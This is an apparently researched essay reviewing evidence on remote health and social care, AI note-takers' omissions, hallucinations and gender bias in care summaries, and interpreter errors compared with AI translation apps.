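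Spurway, Witney and colleagues (2026) interviewed 54 current or potential patients and 35 professionals for *Safeguarding During Remote Sexual and Reproductive Health Consultations in England and Wales*. Clinicians described listening for tone, background noise and hesitation. One had invited a woman in for a smear test she didn't need because her partner controlled the telephone. Another doctor kept asking about domestic violence by telephone and hearing "no", so the notes of those calls would show repeated denials of abuse. But one patient promised to explain everything when they met in person, and another took two years to come back and disclose the abuse.

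Clinicians may also ask less when they can't see the patient. A nurse told Spurway and colleagues that not knowing whether a caller was alone could become an excuse to skip difficult questions. In the American survey *Telehealth and Access to HIV Care for Youth*, about 79% of clinicians reported often discussing home and work life in telehealth visits, compared with 95% in person.

But some clients find distance helpful. A GP in Dixon's study supported a woman in a controlling relationship who pretended their calls were for work so that she could lock her door. Some patients in the sexual health study said they would find discussing abuse less distressing if nobody was sitting opposite them. One nurse thought remote working did not harm safeguarding, as long as staff stayed curious.

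There is even evidence that patients can be more willing to disclose partner violence to a screen than to a person. Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, replaced spoken questions with private ones on the examination room's computer. The share of patients reporting violence in the past year rose from 0.1% to 1.5%, far more than the increase in the number screened could explain. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, a review, describes a study in which 250 women answered both ways. Of these, 85 disclosed violence to a computer and 67 to a health professional, including seven who hadn't told the computer. In another study in the review, women disclosed less to a computer.

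So a machine may be good at asking about abuse. In Lenert's trial, though, the clinic provided privacy, and an AI system that rings a client at home can't send her husband out of the room. It could ask every client whether they are free to talk, so that the question doesn't single anyone out, but a frightened client might still say yes when she isn't.

### Fewer reports or less abuse?

Recorded abuse fell sharply in many places when people stopped meeting face to face in 2020. Abuse itself may have fallen, so the drop in records is not a reliable measure of what remote services miss.

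For domestic abuse, the first explanation looks stronger. *Impact of the first national COVID-19 lockdown on referral of women* (Panovska-Griffiths, Szilassy and colleagues, 2022) found that GP practices in 33 areas referred 27% fewer women to a specialist programme during the first lockdown than in the periods before and after it. Calls to the national helpline in England rose by about 60% in 2020. Before the pandemic, referrals had also tended to fall during school holidays, when families spend more time together and a woman may have fewer chances to speak alone.

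The evidence on children is harder to interpret. Bullinger, Boy and colleagues (2023) found in *Home, but Left Alone* that reports of child maltreatment in the US state of Georgia fell by 58%, mostly because education staff, who can't report bruises they don't see, made fewer of them. In *Trends in U.S. Emergency Department Visits*, Swedo, Idaikkadar and colleagues (2020) found that emergency visits for child abuse and neglect were 53% lower in four weeks of spring 2020 than a year earlier, but the number that led to a hospital admission held steady through the year. If abuse had halved, admissions should have fallen too, so milder cases were probably going unseen.

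Other hospital figures suggest the opposite. UCSF's *Child Abuse Surges in Times of Crisis* (2021) describes a study of young children at 52 American children's hospitals, where treatment for physical abuse fell steeply but the share of severe injuries hardly changed. If only the mild cases had disappeared, we would expect that share to have risen. In Tufts Now's *Pediatric researcher Robert Sege explains a pandemic paradox* (2022), the paediatrician argues that the expected epidemic of abuse never came, noting that admissions for abusive head injuries fell along with reports.

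Lãzãrescu, Benichi and colleagues found in *Abusive Head Trauma in Infants During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) that the number of infants with abusive head trauma in Paris was stable in 2020 and nearly doubled in 2021. Nine of the 32 infants in 2021 died, compared with two of 50 in the three years before the pandemic. *Child maltreatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a review in which 13 studies found an increase in maltreatment and eight found a decrease. Many of the decreases came from official records, which depend on somebody noticing maltreatment and reporting it.

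Reports of abuse probably fell more than abuse itself, but the true trend seems to have varied by place and type of abuse. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of telephone or video appointments, because lockdown also closed schools, put people out of work and kept families indoors. A council that replaced visits with AI calls and then recorded fewer safeguarding concerns would also struggle to tell whether fewer clients were being harmed or fewer cases were being noticed, and it would have an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation.

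### Where remote care does as well

Remote care often matches in-person care in randomised trials. *Highlights of ASCO 2024* reports a trial by Temel and colleagues in which 1,250 people with advanced lung cancer met a palliative care clinician every four weeks, either in person or by telehealth. Quality of life was equivalent in the two groups after 24 weeks.

Psychiatry has similar results. A meta-analysis by Hagi and colleagues, summarised in *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, pooled 26 comparisons with 2,290 patients and found no significant overall difference between remote and in-person care. *Delivery of Allied Health Interventions Using Telehealth Modalities* pooled nine trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 848 people. The result slightly favoured meeting in person, but the difference could have been due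 to chance.

The broadest review, *Effectiveness of telehealth versus in-person care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, covered 77 studies and found mostly small differences in patients' health, though 61% of the studies had a serious or high risk of bias. Patients whose first visit was by telehealth generally missed fewer appointments, which matters for clients who struggle to leave home, but they were less likely to be up to date with laboratory tests.

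These findings are compatible with those of Payne and colleagues. The patients in the cancer and therapy trials already had a diagnosis and saw a clinician repeatedly, and their care was largely conversation. Payne's patients often had a new or changing illness that nobody had identified. A trial of 1,250 people would also be very unlikely to detect a harm as rare as the deaths in her study. The trials are good evidence for remote therapy and planned follow-up, but weak evidence for using the telephone to find out whether a frail person is getting worse.

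### How far the comparison with AI holds

The losses in the table's telephone column also apply when an AI system phones a client. The system can't smell the house or see her walk, and neither can anyone who reads its report. The case of the pregnant woman applies too, because the clinician was in the same position as someone reading an AI record. The clinician had received a coherent history from an intermediary that had asked the wrong questions, and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

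The reassuring findings apply less well when an AI system is the only channel. In the trials of remote therapy and palliative care, a clinician talked to the patient and could hear a change of voice and ask again. The trainee GP did the same with the man who wanted painkillers. Someone reading an AI record can do neither without ringing the client, so even if a video appointment is equivalent to a visit, that doesn't show that an AI summary is equivalent to either.

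However, AI might make some of the human failures rarer. In one of Payne's cases, a receptionist promised a breathless woman an emergency call from the doctor, was distracted by someone in the waiting room and forgot to put her on the list. The woman died that afternoon. Software is less likely to leave a caller off the list, and it needn't cut a conversation short because the doctor is running late or skip the question about violence because it is awkward to ask.

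AI analysis of voice or video might also recover some of the lost signals. Software can measure pauses, coughs and changes of pitch in a recording, and a camera can pick up the movement of breathing. Neither Payne's team nor the safeguarding researchers tested such software, so their work can't show how often it would be right. It would probably be most useful for spotting change in a client it had many earlier recordings of. But a slow answer can mean pain, confusion, a bad line or a husband in the doorway, and the professional couldn't tell which from a label such as "hesitant".

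The software would also need to detect when a call requires video. One GP in Payne's study took a call from a father who didn't seem very concerned about his sick child. The GP had a hunch that he was playing it down and switched to video, which showed the skin between the child's ribs sucking in with each breath. Software that analysed only the original call would have had only the father's calm account to assess.

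## Turning a conversation into a summary

If an AI system had answered that father's call, the GP would have received a few written lines instead of his voice. Those lines could mislead even if the speech recogniser got every word right. A summary leaves out most of a conversation, and the system has to choose what to keep before anybody knows what is wrong with the child.

### From recording to permanent record

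An AI note-taker typically turns a conversation into a record in six steps:

1. A phone or computer records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. The professional or the service chooses a template, a set of headings such as "symptoms", "medication" and "plan".
4. A language model writes a draft under those headings.
5. The professional edits the draft.
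6. The professional saves the edited note in the client's permanent record.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, but the language model also removes some. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated appointments to five AI note-takers. Four of them produced transcripts, which averaged about 14 errors that could have affected the note. Two products averaged fewer than seven and the other two more than 20. Only about a fifth of these errors reached the note. The fifth product, which was free, wrote the least accurate notes. It gave users an edited summary instead of a transcript they could check the notes against.

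Some mistakes that get through are absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes software in a Dutch-speaking clinic that changed the stomach medicine pantoprazole to *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol to "patient reports no fun", which a later reader might take for a sign of depression.

The note's format matters too. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial note-takers on 142 consultations, none with a real patient. One product often dropped the diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. In one case the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice for it but not the diagnosis. This happened with both templates the researchers tried, so they attributed it to the product's note format.

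Two of the products made the opposite mistake and wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the doctor had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the rash. Perhaps a heading for the examination makes a language model more likely to put something under it.

In CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, compares the council's note-taker to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits recording and transcribing, but a typist types everything on the tape, while a summary leaves things out. *For the record*, a review, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, whereas deciding what a record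 can safely leave out takes judgment. If the service has deleted the recording, nobody can check what the software left out.

### What a summary can lose

Suppose a social worker visits Jean, who is 82, with an AI note-taker running. Jean's son Martin is there too, and the conversation goes like this:

1. The social worker asks Jean whether she is eating properly.
2. Jean says that she manages.
3. Martin says that she has stopped cooking and lives on toast.
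4. Jean says she had a hot dinner on Sunday, or it might have been the Sunday before.
5. The social worker asks about falls.
6. Martin says there haven't been any.
7. Jean agrees that she hasn't fallen, but mentions that "my legs went from under me" as she got out of the bath.
8. The social worker asks whether she would like a carer in the mornings.
9. Jean supposes so, if it would stop Martin worrying.
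10. Jean asks the social worker not to tell her daughter about the bath.

The note-taker might then produce this draft:

> Jean reports that she is managing but has stopped cooking and lives on toast. She last had a hot meal on Sunday. No falls. She would like a carer in the mornings to help her stay independent.

The errors in this draft could occur even with a perfect transcript. The draft omits the incident in the bathroom and Jean's request to keep it from her daughter. It also inserts "to help her stay independent," which sounds like something from a care plan, when Jean's own reason was that Martin worries.

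Other changes are harder to classify. The summary attributes Martin's claim about the toast to Jean, so a reader can't tell that mother and son may disagree about how she eats. It presents her "supposes so" as a wish. It also omits her doubt about which Sunday it was, which might have been the most useful thing she said if her memory is failing.

"No falls" is an awkward case because both Jean and Martin said there had been none. But a nurse who read "my legs went from under me" would probably call it a fall, whatever Jean called it, and would want to know whether she had felt dizzy. The nurse wouldn't know to ask if the summary said only "No falls".

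Real notes contain the same kinds of change. Fox and colleagues found a choice between two antibiotics recorded as two prescriptions, and an ECG recorded as done that day when the patient still had to book it. In another study, a draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Lost wording probably matters more to some professions than to others. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small usability study, psychologists rated AI notes lower for succinctness than doctors did, possibly because short notes cut the personal background that psychologists want.

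### How often AI notes leave things out or make them up

Researchers often call an insertion a "hallucination". *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports estimates from 1.47% to 61.6% for how often AI summaries of medical text contain one. The estimates vary this much partly because researchers count different things.

Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes, and 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the doctors judged that 44% of these hallucinations could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors also found that the notes wrongly left out information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

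A small rate per sentence can mean a large rate per note. If every sentence in a 30-sentence note had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in the note would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

So more than one note in three would contain a hallucination. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations.

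Studies that count the share of notes with errors get much higher figures. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read out scripts based on 11 real appointments, which two commercial products turned into draft notes. The junior doctors found errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

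Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors in California to rate AI-drafted notes from their own appointments. The doctors reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the notes, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft, for example, left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Two-thirds of the notes had no problems.

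Taylor's figures are especially useful because they come from real appointments. But the doctors could easily have missed problems in the drafts. They had volunteered to try the software, had only their memories to compare the drafts with, and typically spent 38 seconds filling in the form.

Anderson and colleagues were more systematic. For each simulated appointment, they had a list of the key facts that a note should contain. On average, the AI notes omitted or garbled 26.3% of these facts. Omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors, and about three errors per appointment could have caused moderate or severe harm. In the worst case, the doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start antibiotics, but the free product's note listed admission only as something to consider.

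Fox and colleagues had one AI model search the notes for errors. The same model and one from another company then reviewed its findings, with instructions to reject any they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. Of 5,898 suspected errors, 618 remained after review, and 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one. The rate falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a note-taker connected to the patient's record might have got right. One note gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. The products wrote these notes in June and August 2026, so outdated software doesn't explain the errors.

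The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When the researchers gave the same AI reviewer a more lenient instruction on a sample of the suspected errors, it accepted 79.0% of them instead of 9.3%. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

Two clinicians checked some of the results. One upheld 20 of 21 errors, and the other upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Both also thought every rejected error in their samples was genuine. The strict count may well be too low, although clinicians might tend to agree with anything a checker has flagged.

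The studies also disagree about omissions, which made up only 23.1% of the errors in Fox's study, far below Anderson's figure and both of Biro's. But if we count notes instead of errors, Fox found an omission in 15.4%, close to Taylor's 18%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to Fox's study, reports that AI judges do little better than chance at noticing omissions and acknowledges that the main study probably undercounts them.

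I would put more weight on the types of error than on any single rate.

Different evaluators find the same failures with medication, allergies and missing facts. In Taylor's study, the person reading the draft had also been in the room and could often supply what was missing. A care worker reading a summary of an AI system's welfare call has no memory of the conversation to draw on.

### AI note-takers in social work

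A social worker's record can be used as evidence in court, and the child it describes may ask to read it decades later. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute studied how social workers use AI note-takers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its report, *Scribe and Prejudice*, draws on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers but also with managers. The social care organisation CASCAIDr (2026) has summarised the report in detail.

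Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the software halved the time they spent on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes now and then. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Social workers who no longer had to take notes felt more present with families, and some neurodivergent staff found the tools made the job manageable. One interviewee said, "I can't imagine doing my job without it," according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

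The same people described serious errors. One social worker's AI summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, though the client had never mentioned suicide. The social worker noticed and removed the claim. Otherwise, a colleague who later took over the case would have had no reason to doubt it and might have treated the client quite differently.

Choosing what to include was also a problem. Bruff described a document that mentioned details such as the weather or someone's pets, when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments and how much these distressed the child. Such details are harmless in themselves, but they can make a record look thorough when the main point is missing.

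Social workers also disliked the language. Good practice is to write in a "person-centred" way, which means describing clients as individuals and in terms they would recognise. Several interviewees found the AI text academic and formal, and one called the way her tool referred to children "horrific". Asking the software for a warmer version wouldn't necessarily help, because it might add feelings a child never expressed.

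None of the interviewees admitted to leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. People spent anywhere from a couple of minutes to an hour or more checking a draft. The study can't show how common the errors are, because it included so few interviews and didn't compare notes with recordings.

Most councils mainly measured hours saved, visits made and the length of waiting lists, although a few with more resources had evaluated the tools in depth and involved people with experience of care. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. That would help people on the waiting list, but a social worker who makes twice as many visits will probably remember less about each one when the draft arrives. Morgan says Dumfries and Galloway doesn't use the time saved to give its staff more cases.

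### The same records with the gender changed

A careful social worker can spot a false report of suicidal thoughts. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute points out in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), an article about the study, that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder to notice. Each summary could look reasonable by itself.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. He took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the gender swapped, and had the models summarise both. Since only the gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

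Rickman compared two models released in 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, with two from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. He generated 29,616 pairs of summaries in all, according to Local Government Lawyer.

Gemma played down women's physical and mental health needs. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in summaries about men, and was more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives the example of an 84-year-old man whom Gemma described as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, Gemma described her as "independent" despite her limitations.

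Both descriptions could be true of the same person, so a social worker would struggle to object to either. But someone deciding how many hours of care to fund might well give more to the man.

Llama 3 showed no signs of bias, according to the study's lay summary, *Gender bias in large language models (LLMs) in adult social care* (2024). So language models don't inevitably produce this bias, and a council could ask suppliers to run this kind of test before it buys. The result for Gemma may not hold for the versions released since. The test also can't detect bias that was already in the records. If the social workers who wrote them had played down women's needs, both versions of a record would contain the same understated account.

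### Summaries for relatives

Some call services and companion devices can also send summaries to relatives. A daughter who lives far away will probably want to know whether her mother answered, what she ate and whether anything seemed wrong. A system that writes summaries for the daughter will tend to pick out the worrying parts.

The most worrying thing Jean told the social worker was about the bathroom, and she asked them not to tell her daughter. If she had told an AI caller instead and the system had passed it on, her daughter would have had useful information, but Jean would have had good reason to say less next time. If the system had left it out, her daughter might have taken a cheerful summary to mean that all was well.

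Someone who knew the family could perhaps resolve this, for instance by persuading Jean to tell her daughter herself. A service can at least ask clients what they are willing to share and read them the summary before sending it. That won't be enough for someone with dementia who forgets that anyone else receives the summary, or for someone whose relative controls or frightens them.

Knowing the client gives relatives one advantage over professionals as readers. If a summary says that a woman enjoyed the fish, her son may notice the error at once because she has never eaten fish. He is less likely to know that a mild phrase about tiredness could matter with her heart condition.

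Carers seem to worry about privacy when AI takes the notes. Meers, Leishman and Salter surveyed carers in England for *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026). Meers told the CELCIS webinar that the team had randomly given carers different descriptions of a care assessment. Carers rated the assessment lower for privacy when an AI tool took the notes than when the social worker did, but higher for gathering enough information for a fair decision. The survey was about council records, though, and clients might feel differently about a summary that goes to their own children.

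### Are human notes any better?

Jean's social worker might have written a worse note herself, from memory, late at night. Parker accepts that AI tools, used responsibly, may do as well as or better than an overstretched social worker. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study said that the software caught things they might have forgotten. Hospital staff also leave things out. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes missing data as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation.

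Direct comparisons of AI and human notes give mixed results. In one, researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated appointments to 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, and raters scored the notes without knowing which came from AI. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Federal Practitioner reported that, for a patient with back pain, the humans averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI tools 20.3. The gap was especially wide for recordings with background noise or a speaker in a mask.

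*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reported the opposite result from a hospital trial. Across 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, the AI notes averaged about 37 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes about 35. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate.

These results may be compatible. The Veterans Health Administration's clinicians wrote their notes without the usual pressures of a clinic, while the hospital compared AI notes with what its clinicians normally produce. AI notes may be better than rushed notes but worse than careful ones. But both studies used versions of the same scoring system, which isn't very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.07.

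*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison on hallucinations. Some of the researchers worked for Suki, the note-taking company whose AI notes they compared with notes doctors had written for the same appointments. According to Fox and colleagues, raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. They doubt that the measure captures only invented content, because it flagged so many of the doctors' notes. Even so, an AI error rate means little without the rate for human notes on the same test.

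Summaries may work best when the professional and the AI write them together. *For the record* reports that approval was highest for notes clinicians had drafted together with AI. Jean's social worker can work this way, and she can add the bathroom incident because she heard about it.

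## What interpreters show about relying on someone in the middle

If Jean had spoken only Portuguese, her social worker would have learned about the bathroom only if an interpreter passed it on. Jean couldn't have checked whether the interpreter did, because she wouldn't have understood the English. Interpreted visits are the longest-studied case of two people depending on someone in the middle whose work they can't judge.

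The research uses recordings so that someone fluent in both languages can later compare each remark with the interpreter's version, which neither the doctor nor the patient could do at the time. *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation* (2004), a study of 13 Spanish-speaking families at children's clinics, divided its transcripts into stretches of speech in a single language.

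### What interpreters change

Researchers commonly sort interpreters' errors into five types:

| Type | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | Didn't pass on a question about drug allergies |
| Addition | Puts in something nobody said | Told a mother to put a steroid cream on her child's whole body, when it was only for a rash on the face |
| Substitution | Replaces one thing with another | Confused tablespoons of medicine with teaspoons |
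| Editorialising | Offers a personal opinion or advice | Told a mother not to answer personal questions |
| False fluency | Uses a word or phrase that is wrong or doesn't exist in the other language | Turned a remark about autoimmune disease into one about "self-prevention" |

The allergy question, the cream and the advice to the mother come from a 2003 study by Glenn Flores, an American paediatrician, and his colleagues. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* (Chauhan, Walton and colleagues, 2020) lists all three, along with the case of an interpreter who told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children normally swallow, in both ears. Flores mentioned the spoons in an article for Physician's Weekly about a later study.

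The phrase "self-prevention" comes from a test of translations in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026). A second translator had put the phrase back into English, so the error may not be entirely the first translator's.

Doctors and nurses also commit false fluency errors when they speak Spanish themselves. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 58% of these errors happened while the interpreter was out of the room or on the telephone. In the other 42%, the interpreter didn't correct the mistake. Someone in the middle can catch errors as well as make them, but only if they are listening and willing to interrupt.

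### How many errors matter

In a 2003 study, Flores and his colleagues taped 13 visits to a children's clinic and found 396 interpreter errors, about 31 per visit, according to *Interpreter errors are common*. They judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's care.

In the later, larger study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, but judged that only 18% could have had clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained ones such as relatives or hospital staff, and 20% with no interpreter.

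The two studies found almost the same number of errors per visit, but the share that was potentially harmful differed greatly. The figures work out to about 19 potentially harmful errors per visit in the first study and six in the second. Differences in the interpreters, the kinds of visit or how the researchers defined a harmful error could explain this, so it would be unwise to treat either percentage as typical of interpreting.

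A percentage also needs a count beside it. Among the professionals in the 2012 study, those with less than 100 hours of training made a median of 33 errors per visit, of which 12% could have mattered. Those with more training made 12, of which 2% could have mattered. Multiplying these gives a rough number of potentially harmful errors per visit:

- less training: 33 × 0.12 ≈ 4
- more training: 12 × 0.02 ≈ 0.24, or about one in every four visits

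The better-trained interpreters therefore made perhaps a sixteenth as many potentially harmful errors, a bigger difference than in either figure alone. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by a percentage of all errors, and because only 20 of the visits had a professional interpreter.

For the same reason, the 20% and 22% figures don't show that using an untrained interpreter is as bad as having none. People without an interpreter may say much less to each other, so there are fewer chances for error.

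Years of experience made no significant difference in the 2012 study. Perhaps interpreters learn little from experience because they rarely find out about their mistakes. A mother who needs an interpreter doesn't understand English well enough to notice a mistake, and a doctor who gets a plausible answer has no reason to suspect one.

A potentially harmful error may not hurt the patient. Chauhan and colleagues cite evidence of actual harm from an American study of 1,083 reports of adverse events in hospitals. Among patients with limited English, 49.1% of the events caused physical harm, compared with 29.5% among English speakers. Communication failures contributed to 52.4% and 35.9% of the events, respectively. These percentages are shares of the events that staff reported, not of all patients. A study in a children's hospital found no clear overall increase in serious medical events among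 families who asked for an interpreter, although the risk was about twice as high for Spanish speakers.

Kwan and colleagues found no agreement among 37 studies on whether interpreters work best in person, by telephone or by video. Two studies did find fewer errors with remote simultaneous interpreting, in which the interpreter starts speaking almost as soon as the speaker does. This may be because the interpreter has less to remember. Software can store a long answer word for word, so it doesn't have this particular weakness.

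### Deciding what is worth passing on

Interpreters sometimes forget a sentence, but they also deliberately decide what the doctor needs to know or what the patient ought to hear. Researchers call these choices *gatekeeping*. American Medical Network's *Interpreters in ER may limit medical errors* (2012) gives an example from the Massachusetts study. A family friend told the doctor that a child took no medication and had no drug allergies, without asking the mother. The friend may well have been right, but to the doctor it sounded like the mother's answer.

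Interpreters who know the patient well may be especially prone to adding to what the patient says. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019) studied relatives interpreting for 20 emergency department patients in Tehran who spoke Azeri but not Persian. The researchers asked the relatives to translate everything and add nothing, but the relatives made 34 additions and 13 omissions when they put the patients' words into Persian. Relatives who lived with the patient added significantly more than those who didn't.

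Labaf and colleagues suggest that relatives were covering for things they had forgotten, or drawing on what they already knew about the patient's health. If only a relative is available, they recommend choosing one who doesn't live with the patient. That would probably reduce additions but could also lose useful information. A daughter who adds that her father has stopped taking his tablets may be telling the doctor the most important thing in the interview, but the doctor hears it as the father's own account. The reviewers counted errors without writing down the words, so we can't tell how many of the additions were of this kind.

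Children leave things out for other reasons. According to AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety site, child interpreters are often embarrassed by questions about periods or bowel movements and tend to ignore them. One 11-year-old made 58 errors while interpreting at a sibling's appointment, and 84% of them could have had clinical consequences. Parents may also avoid mentioning violence or drug use in front of the child. According to InSight+ (2026), adult relatives sometimes hold back distressing news or answer for the patient.

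An AI interpreter has an advantage over an 11-year-old because it isn't embarrassed by bowel movements and has no family secrets to protect, but it can still alter a message before translating it. LingualAI, an app developed at UTHealth Houston, turns speech into text and then "refines" the text, using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary, before translating it. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating LingualAI* (2026) that errors can arise at this stage, particularly when a phrase is ambiguous.

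The refinement presumably corrects many misheard drug names. But if it changed Jean's "my legs went from under me" to "leg weakness", even a perfect translation would not describe a fall.

### The interpreter's rules

Professional interpreters have rules against gatekeeping. NCIHC (2025), the American council for healthcare interpreting, points to a national code of ethics and standards of practice, which share medicine's principle of doing no harm. In the consulting room, the rules mostly require interpreters to convey everything that is said, speak in the first person and be open about when they intervene.

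Completeness means that the interpreter passes on everything, including remarks that seem rude or beside the point, so the doctor decides what is relevant. First-person speech means that if the patient says "I'm frightened", the interpreter says "I'm frightened", instead of "she says she's frightened". This discourages summarising, because it is hard to shorten what someone says while speaking as them. It also keeps clear whose words are whose, which the AI draft about Jean failed to do when it attributed Martin's remark about the toast to her.

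Interpreters sometimes need to speak for themselves, for instance when a word has two meanings or the patient seems lost. The rule is to tell both sides when they do, for example by saying "the interpreter would like to ask what she means by dizzy". *Interpreter errors are common* recommends asking people to slow down or repeat themselves.

Translation software can easily translate in the first person. It can also be designed to translate everything that is said, and it won't skip a question just because the answer might take too long. An AI note-taker writes a summary in the third person, so it can't do either.

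Announcing interventions is much harder for software, because it would have to detect when it had changed something or might be wrong. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that translation systems aren't designed to detect their own likely failures, and that their output sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. She imagines a patient who uses an idiom for tightness in the chest. The software translates it as "discomfort" and the doctor thinks the problem can wait, whereas a good interpreter would have asked what the patient meant.

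Her argument is a little too sweeping. Emma asks callers to spell words it can't recognise, so software can request clarification when it has misheard something. LingualAI's designers intend it to monitor its own confidence and bring in a human interpreter when a translation is uncertain or the stakes are high, but Singh and colleagues didn't test whether it does this reliably. The chest case would be hard because "discomfort" is an ordinary word that fits the sentence, so the software might give the translation a high confidence score.

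### Two tests that seem to disagree

Singh and colleagues compared the LingualAI app with two certified interpreters on 33 scripted lines from ear, nose and throat appointments, in English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5. They weren't told which recordings came from the app, but they could probably tell from its synthetic voice. The researchers had decided in advance to count the app as no worse than the interpreters if its average was less than 0.3 points lower, after allowing for uncertainty.

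LingualAI passed the tests of meaning (4.70 against the interpreters' 4.82), terminology (4.75 against 4.81) and completeness (4.73 against 4.87). It failed on clarity and did worst on fluency (3.72 against 4.86). The clinicians were also less confident about using its translations with patients.

A ten-minute conversation through the app would cost about three or four cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. The app took an average of 9.7 seconds to translate each message. The researchers consider this a normal conversational pause, but it seems long, especially if the listener has dementia.

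Feinberg and colleagues got a much worse result for Google Translate. They took 14 passages from recordings of American doctors talking to patients. One of the researchers read the passages aloud to the app, while interpreters heard the original recordings. Other translators put both sets of translations back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which was which judged whether any errors were clinically significant. Across six languages, 33.3% of the app's passages had such an error, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'.

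The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. LingualAI's test used only Spanish, where Google Translate also did fairly well:

| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreter: passages with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
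| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The tasks were different too. Singh's scripts had tidy lines such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?" Feinberg's passages averaged 78.5 words and sounded like real doctors thinking aloud ("could be ah a cyst which I'll see if you have any cysts"). A long passage gives the software more chances to go wrong, and one serious mistake was enough to fail the passage. One translation dropped the "even" from "even if you don't have a headache", which reversed an instruction about what to do every morning.

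The difference in measures may matter most, because an average rating can hide a few bad errors among many good translations. Suppose a clinician gives six translations a 5 and the seventh, which is dangerously wrong, a 3. The average is 33 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.71, nearly the same as LingualAI's score for meaning. Google Translate's error rate in Spanish was also one in seven. The two results for Spanish may therefore be much closer than they look, although the systems are different and nobody has given them the same test.

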